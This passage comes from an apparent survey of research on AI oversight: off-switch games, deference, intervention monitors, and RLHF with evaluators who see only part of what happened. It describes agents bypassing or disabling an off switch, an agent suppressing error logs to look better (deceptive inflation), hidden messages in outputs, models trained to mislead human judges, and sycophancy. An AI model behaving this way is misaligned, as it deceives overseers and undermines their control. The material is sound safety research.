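where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human makes the wrong decision 27% of the time if the action is worth +10 or −10, but less than 1% of the time if it is worth +50 or −50.

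If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the permission curve) − |μ| × P(human overrides the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to permit an action when it is slightly better. The last term is what the robot would lose if the overrides came at random. Waiting helps the robot when it is very uncertain and the human can tell good actions from bad ones.

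Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler could not recognise a driving problem, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. The formula for human error also doesn't fit a toddler, whose mistakes don't become rarer as the stakes rise.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but this can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty lowered its value more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain will wait for the human but be too inefficient to be useful.

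In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

### When inferring preferences beats obedience

A human who gives many orders reveals more about what they want than one who makes a single decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants and acts on its estimate.

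Suppose an owner always prefers the same drink but orders the wrong one 20% of the time. Each order for coffee multiplies the odds that the owner prefers coffee to tea by four, and each order for tea divides them by four. After two orders for coffee and one for tea, the odds are four to one in favour of coffee, so the inferring robot makes coffee even if the latest order was for tea. Eventually it makes the right drink almost every time, while the obedient robot stays at 80%.

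Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that makes the best use of the human's orders does at least as well on average as an obedient one in every round. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. To do better than the obedient robot, the other robot has to disobey sometimes, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right. It can improve more on a less reliable human's orders, but doing so takes longer because each order is weaker evidence of what the human wants.

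These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. If the owner wants tea whenever they have a cold, and the robot's model leaves out health, the robot will treat those orders as mistakes and keep making coffee. Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by leaving out some features that determined the human's preferences. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot then obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed one that always followed orders.

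If a robot ignores prior beliefs and infers the preferences that make the orders it has received most probable, misjudging the human's error rate does not change its actions. Combining the orders with a prior is the best method when the model is correct, but misjudging the error rate can then change what the robot does.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. Suppose a robot compares three routes by length alone, and its owner orders it to take the one of middle length because it avoids a steep hill. The robot would never choose that route itself, whether it thought the owner preferred shorter or longer routes. Such orders should be rare if the robot's model includes every feature that matters to the owner. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had received no others. If it often would not have, it keeps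 obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The test can't detect every gap. An order for tea makes sense even to a robot that knows nothing about colds, because some people prefer tea.

### When the agent knows something the human does not

In both models, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The agent and the human share the same payoff, but each sees only some of the facts. As before, the agent can act, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

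In their main example, an agent writes code to delete files from a human's computer. The human knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The agent knows whether the code is of the legacy type, written for 1.0, or the modern type, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
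| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a human with version 1.0 expects an average of −1 from letting it proceed, so the human switches it off. A human with version 2.0 expects +2 and permits the code. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The players can do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits for the human only when the code is modern. The human makes the same decisions as before, and the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best possible payoff. The agent now bypasses the human in half the cases, even though the human is rational and wants the same thing. It sometimes loses 1 by running legacy code on version 2.0, but it gains the 3 that a human with version 1.0 would have given up because they could not rule out code that would crash the computer.

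If the agent could tell the human which type of code it had written, it could always wait and the payoff would be 2. This illustrates a theorem that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the agent always defers. The same is true if the human knows everything the agent knows. If instead the agent knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

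### More information can mean less deference

Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues prove that giving either player more information, or letting the two exchange more messages, never lowers the best achievable payoff. However, a variation on the file example shows that a better-informed human does not always receive more deference. The operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

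| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always waiting. The human permits the code on version 2.0 and blocks it otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the human can see the full number, the agent does best by running code A at once and waiting only with code B. The human blocks code B on version 1.0 and permits it on the other two, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

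The better-informed human can now identify the one disastrous combination, but only if the agent handles code A without waiting for the human. If the agent still waited every time, the payoff would be 7/6, which keeps half of the improvement. A designer who values the off switch for other reasons could accept this loss of 1/6. One such reason, which Garber and colleagues give, is that the payoff in the game may not capture everything the human cares about.

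Extra communication that falls short of a full report can have the same effect. The full version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that allowing the agent one more possible message can change its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

In some of these games, the human can learn something from the agent's decision to wait. For example, a human who knows that the agent runs legacy code without asking can infer from a request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores this clue and decides only from their own observations. With such a human, giving the agent more information still never lowers the payoff, but giving the human more information sometimes does. In those cases, an agent that wants the best for the human could have a reason to keep the human less informed.

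These theorems show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice. The model also assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that both players find the best pair of policies.

### Why a request for oversight must be credible

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking and gives each side private information. Only the human knows how much each outcome matters, and only the agent knows how likely each outcome is.

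In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to quickly grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the human operator on the floor can't see this. If the bracket is sound, the grasp will probably save time, and its average value to the operator is +430. If the bracket is damaged, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, which the operator values at −1,000, a 20% chance that the item falls, valued at −700, and a 10% chance of an outcome worth 0. The average is then −840.

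The operator believes that the bracket is damaged with probability 0.30, and therefore estimates the value of the grasp as

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

On this estimate, the grasp should go ahead. Suppose the robot finds that the bracket is damaged. It can act or ask for oversight, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence about the bracket, the estimate stays at +49 and the operator lets the grasp proceed. Asking would then incur the penalty without preventing the grasp. The robot therefore acts without asking, and the stack probably topples, even though the robot knew about the damage and the operator could have stopped the grasp.

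Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is damaged. A request tells the operator that the grasp is worth −840, and the operator stops it. The robot is unsure how the operator values the outcomes. It gives a 50% chance to the values above and a 50% chance that the operator would want the grasp to go ahead anyway. Compared with never asking, the average gain is

0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

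The 0.30 affects the size of this gain but not whether asking is worthwhile. That depends only on whether the robot puts the probability of an objection above 100/840, or about 12%. When requests are not credible, the operator's prior belief also matters. The operator's estimate becomes negative only if the probability of damage exceeds 430/1,270, or about 34%. An operator who started at 35% would have intervened when asked, so in this example a difference of five percentage points determines whether the robot's knowledge is useful.

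A request is credible only if the robot makes it selectively. If the robot asked about every grasp, the operator would learn nothing about the bracket from a request and would still estimate +49, while asking would subtract 100 from the value of each grasp. Asking can still be worthwhile with some false alarms. Suppose the robot also asks about a share x of the safe grasps, and an operator with the values above stops every grasp the robot asks about. Each false alarm loses 100 for asking and, half the time, a grasp worth 430. The gain falls to about 96 − 220x, which reaches zero when the robot asks about 44% of safe grasps. At that point the bracket is still damaged in about half of the cases the robot asks about, so the operator is right to stop those grasps even though the false alarms have eliminated the gain.

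The operator can learn over repeated rounds without any agreement about what requests mean. In the example, a damaged bracket causes a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so the operator will probably learn which it has from the first grasp. But learning this way causes an average loss of 840. When outcomes give weaker evidence, Tong shows that the expected number of rounds is at least L/η, where L is the distance in log-odds between the operator's belief and the 34% threshold, and η is the average evidence from each outcome. With η = 0.05, the operator in the example would need at least 3.6 grasps on average.

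The robot can speed this up by asking even though the operator will ignore the first request. If the operator then realises that the robot asks only about damaged brackets, the next request will work. Tong proves that asking in this way beats never asking if the robot's estimate of the chance that the operator objects exceeds the earlier 12% threshold divided by the discount factor (about 13% for a discount factor of 0.9). Whether it also beats learning from accidents is an open question. The analysis is purely mathematical, so it doesn't show whether real operators would draw the right conclusion from a request.

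### Predicting failure is not enough

Many overseers can't rely on the agent to ask. A common alternative is a learned overseer that predicts whether the agent is about to fail and steps in when the risk looks high. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, show that accurate predictions can still lead to harmful interventions. Stepping in can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. If p is the agent's failure rate on its own, r the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and d the share of successful runs that it ruins, then

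change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic. It scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the critic predicted failure, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again. On a set of question-answering tasks, this cut the success rate from 64% to 38% when the agent was MiniMax-M2.1 and left it unchanged at 70.3% when the agent was GLM-4.7.

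Intervention did help on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that the agents usually failed. In a trial of 50 tasks with a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, the formula predicts that intervention helps only if more than 82% of runs fail, and about 89% of this agent's runs did. In the full test, a warning message raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have added at most 4 to 8 percentage points, because the agents often handled interruptions badly.

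In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain that a failure score doesn't show whether handing the task to a stronger model would help. Suppose two agents, one in situation A and one in situation B, each have an 80% chance of failing if they continue. Success is worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the task over subtracts 0.05. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time in situation A but never in situation B.

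| | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | −0.60 | +0.75 | 0 | Hand over |
| Situation B | −0.60 | −1.05 | 0 | Quit |

An overseer that sees only the 80% has to treat both situations alike. A more accurate failure probability wouldn't help, because 80% is already correct in both. The overseer needs to know the value of intervention, meaning how much intervening would improve the result.

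Zhang and colleagues returned ALFWorld agents to the same point in a task several times and tried each option from there. At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to an expert was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. The researchers then trained two overseers with the same inputs and method, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The average loss compared with the best option was 0.51 for the first overseer and 0.09 for the second.

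The advantage persisted on 300 new tasks, where the overseer's choices affected what happened next and GPT-5.4 took over when called.

| Overseer | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in when predicted failure is high | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the results of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

The better overseer completed more tasks with fewer interventions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this test does not separate the benefit of choosing better moments to hand over from the benefit of knowing when to quit. The gains were also much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer and try again.

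Training such an overseer requires a way to return to the same situation and try another option. On ALFWorld, this took about twice the resources of letting the agent continue, although in a separate experiment, running only a well-chosen quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the benefit. Ordinary records of an agent's work can't replace these trials, because they contain only the result of the option that the agent or its overseer chose.

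## What does training learn from evaluators who see only part of what happened?

In the warehouse example, an operator who could not see a damaged shelf bracket let one bad grasp go ahead. If a robot trains on that operator's ratings, it can learn to do whatever looks good to someone who can't see the bracket, and repeat it at every shelf. Even if the operator is honest, careful and clear about the goal, the learned reward will be wrong, because the operator rates what they think happened.

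### The informed oversight problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to reward an agent that knows things the overseer doesn't, including some that determine whether the agent's action was good. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states the problem formally. Agent A produces an output y, overseer B gives it a reward B(y), and B wants A to maximise some value U(y). This works unless A can predict the errors in B's reward, in which case A earns more by looking for outputs that B overrates.

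B can be more intelligent than A and still fail to judge A's work. In one example, A solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of the solution. B should reward fragments that belong to a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match A's fragment, so it can't tell whether the fragment is good. This case is easy to fix by having A hand in the whole solution.

In the other main example, B wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but A could hide a message in the pixels without B detecting it. B has to give every cat picture the same reward, so A has no reason to leave messages out. Although a short proof can show that a picture contains a message, none can show that it doesn't, so asking A to justify its output doesn't help here.

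If B gave a low reward to everything it doesn't fully understand, it would also discourage actions that work well for reasons that are very hard to explain. B also could not apply this rule consistently, because every action has some consequences that nobody has thought through. Arbital mentions a more ambitious remedy, in which B inspects A's reasoning as well as its output. B then needs to know how A's reasoning works.

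### From a log file to a reward

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns when the agent sees everything but the human evaluator sees only some observations, such as a log file. RLHF trains a policy on a reward model learned from people's comparisons.

Let s stand for everything that happened in an episode and G(s) for its true return. The human sees the observations o(s) and forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each history that could have produced them. The human then values the episode at the average return of those histories:

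G_obs(s) = sum over histories s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

The human's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with G_obs in place of the true return. Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything. If each history always produces the same observations, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF learns G_obs as though it were the true return. Training therefore favours the policy with the highest average G_obs (which Lang and colleagues call J_obs) over the policy with the highest average true return (J).

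In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer for a reward of 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics cards. Success adds 10 to the reward, and failure subtracts 5. The agent can use normal logging or a setting that suppresses error messages. Successes appear in the log either way. Suppose hiding a failure subtracts a further 1.

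The human reads only the log. If it shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, there are two explanations. The agent may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. If the human thinks these equally likely, the log looks worth −2. An openly logged failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore adds 2 to the apparent return and takes 1 from the true one. If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

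| Agent's plan | True return, J | Apparent return, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training picks the plan that hides errors. The human in this example is already fairly suspicious, but would prefer normal logging only if they were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Once the agent has learned to hide errors, every silent log hides a failure, so the correct probability is 100%. Lang and colleagues note that J_obs would equal J if the human knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. People who compare logs during training rarely know either the current policy or the one that training will produce.

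Feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened can be worse than none. Suppose the designers already had a proxy reward that depended on the installer's exit code, which indicates success or failure, but not on whether the agent hid the error. This proxy assigns both ways of installing CUDA a value of 3.5. Correcting it to match the human's judgments would raise the value of the plan that hides errors to 4.5, so the corrected reward would clearly favor the worse plan instead of scoring the two equally.

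### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An episode's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds the true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short. Each is zero if the error goes the other way. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the averages of these errors over a policy's episodes. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy:

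- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows **overjustification** if its E⁻ and its J are both lower than the reference policy's.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation. Half the episodes fail, and the human overestimates each failed episode by 3, so the average overestimate, E⁺, is 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging. The definition depends only on these averages, so it applies whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

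Overjustification is less obvious, because it makes the human better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

The CUDA example can produce this failure too. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the human is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best plan is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true return of 1, but the human sees a silent log and estimates the return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging has a true return of −2.5, which the human estimates correctly. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the human rates a visible failure above a silent log.

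Changing what the human believes about silent logs would not solve this. To the human, a hidden failure looks exactly like stopping and an occasional success looks much better, so hiding errors always appears to have a higher return than stopping. When CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best plan, but standard RLHF never learns it.

Lang and colleagues prove that every failure in this model takes one of these two forms. Take a policy that is best for J_obs but not for J, and compare it with one that is best for J but not for J_obs. If the observations are deterministic, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof follows from the definitions, which imply that

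J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

The first policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

The theorem assumes that the human averages correctly over the possible histories, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic. When they used a simulated human to train agents on their examples, the CUDA agent switched from hiding errors to normal logging exactly where the theory predicted.

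### Recovering the true reward

Part of the error arises because the learning algorithm treats a judgment of a log as a judgment of the whole episode. If the designers know what the human believes after seeing each log, they can account for those beliefs when training the reward model. In some cases this recovers the true return.

Lang and colleagues show this with a second installation task. Installing Python is worth 1, and the agent can then try to install NumPy, a Python library, which is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. Normal logging now records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation looks the same as stopping after Python. Verbose logging shows the success but subtracts 1, because the user doesn't want to read the long output.

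If NumPy installs successfully half the time, normal logging is best, with a true return of 3, compared with 2.5 for verbose logging and 1 for stopping. Standard RLHF never learns to use normal logging, because stopping produces the same log as a successful install and can't fail. If the human is 90% sure that a silent log means NumPy is installed, the agent learns to stop and gets credit for installing it. If the human is only 10% sure, the agent learns to use verbose logging.

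The human's comparisons still contain enough information to correct the error. Take the trusting human, and count doing nothing as zero. The comparisons show that the silent log looks worth 5.5. They also show that a failed NumPy installation is worth −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python must be worth 1, and so must stopping after Python. The value x of a silent success then follows from the human's known belief:

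0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5

This gives x = 6, so NumPy is worth 5, which is correct.

The CUDA example can't be solved this way. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the human thinks both kinds are equally likely and each is truly worth 10, then values of 0 with normal logging and 20 with suppressed errors would fit every comparison just as well. An agent trained on those incorrect values would hide errors.

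Lang and colleagues prove that, if the human's beliefs are known, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant and a set of possible changes called the ambiguity:

ker B ∩ im Γ

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the human's beliefs for every possible log. The second part, im Γ, contains every change that could come from a different reward for individual states. A change in both parts leaves all the human's choices the same but can alter which policy is best. More comparisons can't rule out such a change, just as a longer training record could not show whether response A or response B was the hack in the earlier rounding example.

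In an experiment with a simulated human, standard RLHF failed in all four settings that Lang and colleagues tried. Training with the correct beliefs found the best policy in both NumPy settings and one of the two CUDA settings. The researchers attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA settings. In the other one, where the task had an even chance of success, the agent still hid errors. The researchers also constructed a case in which some returns that fit all the comparisons lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

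It is also hard to know what people believe, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to the reward. For a software assistant, these might include whether the program runs and whether the agent concealed an error. Designers could also combine a few judgments made with full information, which are harder to get, with many easier ones made without it. Or they could let the human question the agent about what the log leaves out, though this requires some way to find out what the agent actually believes.

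### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

Any model of a person's beliefs will contain errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return. The constant of proportionality can be large. If the designers assume that the trusting human is 85% sure about NumPy when the true figure is 90%, they infer a value of about 5.3 instead of 5. If they assume 5% for the sceptical human when the true figure is 10%, they infer 10 instead of 5. Both assumptions are off by five percentage points, but the sceptical human's judgments depend so little on NumPy's value that the error doubles the estimate.

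*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies rewards that a system infers from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task instead of comparing results. The system assumes a model of how people act given their goals, then chooses the reward parameter θ that makes the observed actions most likely.

The paper's first result is that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true θ is very far from the inferred one. A simplified version of the paper's example shows why. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and people with a low θ prefer low numbers while people with a high θ prefer high ones. The system observes one action, 0.9, and infers a high θ.

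Suppose that real people differ from the model in one way. Those with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in a window one trillionth wide around 0.9. They still choose a number in this window only about once in a thousand times, so the model remains nearly right about how everyone behaves. But the observed action is now overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001.

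Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely, because the bias has to sit exactly at the actions in the data. Their second result excludes these cases. It assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of θ, both for the real human and in the model. Roughly, this means that once a rising θ has started to make an action less likely, a further rise can't make it more likely again. Under this assumption,

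average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between real and modelled behaviour

where c measures how strongly concave the function is. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a better model of the human gives a better guarantee. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation task that violates the assumption.

The guarantee can be loose. For a person with false beliefs about the effects of actions, they prove that the divergence is at most

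2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

times the error in those beliefs, where γ is the discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a γ of 0.9, this is 800 times the error.

The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too much about immediate rewards, and small errors in the model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model more like these players, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

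Both groups' positive results assume that a correct model of the human would be enough to identify the true reward, but it would not be enough in the CUDA example.

### What happened with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same problem in experiments with people. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. The models had about seven billion parameters.

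The training rewards were meant to resemble human judgment. For the questions, the researchers used either a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments or a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

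Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge responses from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had the passage but only three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct responses barely changed. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

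| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong responses approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the general reward model, about half of the answers were correct both before and after training. The evaluators' J, the measure of signal strength from the section on accuracy, therefore fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

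Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its programs were harder to read. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test suite, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58%. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests the reward was the cause.

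Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that the reward was worse than the original paper had described. The reward models for the question-answering task received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When they reran the original setup, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

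They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, the full passage for both models, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Withholding the passage therefore stopped the model from learning the task, but did not always cause reward hacking.

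Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They found a milder version of the flaw in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either. But those judges had other help that the reward models lacked. The human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because developers would normally let a reward model see the text it judges.

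### Ratings before and after the outcome

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from paid annotators and feedback from a product's users, and they accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. Users often rate an answer as soon as they read it, before they can know whether the advice was good.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were in effect a correction that made an existing reward worse. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, we can't tell from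 this case how much of the harm came from the ratings.

One remedy is to let evaluators see the consequences of an answer before they rate it. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether a camera is waterproof, and the assistant doesn't know. If customers rate the answer immediately, a confident yes gets a 5 and an honest "I'm not sure" gets a 3. Suppose also that 40% of such cameras are waterproof, and that customers who find out theirs isn't would lower their rating to 1. If they rate after finding out, the confident yes averages 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is lower than the honest answer's 3.

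Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating them. Evaluators see a simulated account of what happens after the conversation and then give feedback. In three tasks where a model acted as a consultant, and in experiments with people, training on this feedback made the model's advice more useful than training on immediate feedback did, while users remained highly satisfied. The benefits also carried over between tasks.

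A simulated outcome helps only if it reveals the missing fact. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. In the CUDA example, if the simulation showed the user trying to run CUDA and finding it missing, the evaluator would still not know whether the agent had never tried to install it or had failed and hidden the error.

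## What happens when the agent is trained against its overseer's judgment?

Developers usually measure an overseer's accuracy on a sample of responses before training starts. Training can then move the model towards the responses that the overseer rewards by mistake, as the experiments with trigger words showed.

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect without any training. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. On a random sample the reward model looks nearly perfect, but it picks a bad response whenever the n responses include one. That happens 1% of the time if n is 10, 10% if n is 100, 63% if n is 1,000 and 99% if n is 5,000. The reward model is equally accurate in every case, so the increase comes entirely from searching more responses. Reinforcement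 learning also searches for high-scoring responses, and it makes each highly rewarded mistake more likely to recur.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. They had it label pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they then optimised a language model against a small reward model, the large model's score for its responses rose at first and later fell.

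The curve depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy:

- best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak occurs at about 147 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

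Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the language model could move further before the true reward fell. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty only made the language model stop earlier along the same curve, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

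Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Exploitable errors like this did the most damage in the experiments with faulty verifiers. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores two points higher is on average one point better, so noise halves the benefit of a higher score but doesn't reverse it.

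### How far the preference data can take a policy

Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly to fit people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the earlier formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

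The 2022 study also found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about any others. The policy can't expect to do better than picking the best suitable response among those 2M, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average.

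The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Collecting a thousand times as many comparisons justifies increasing the KL budget by about 7. If developers increase it further, they risk optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

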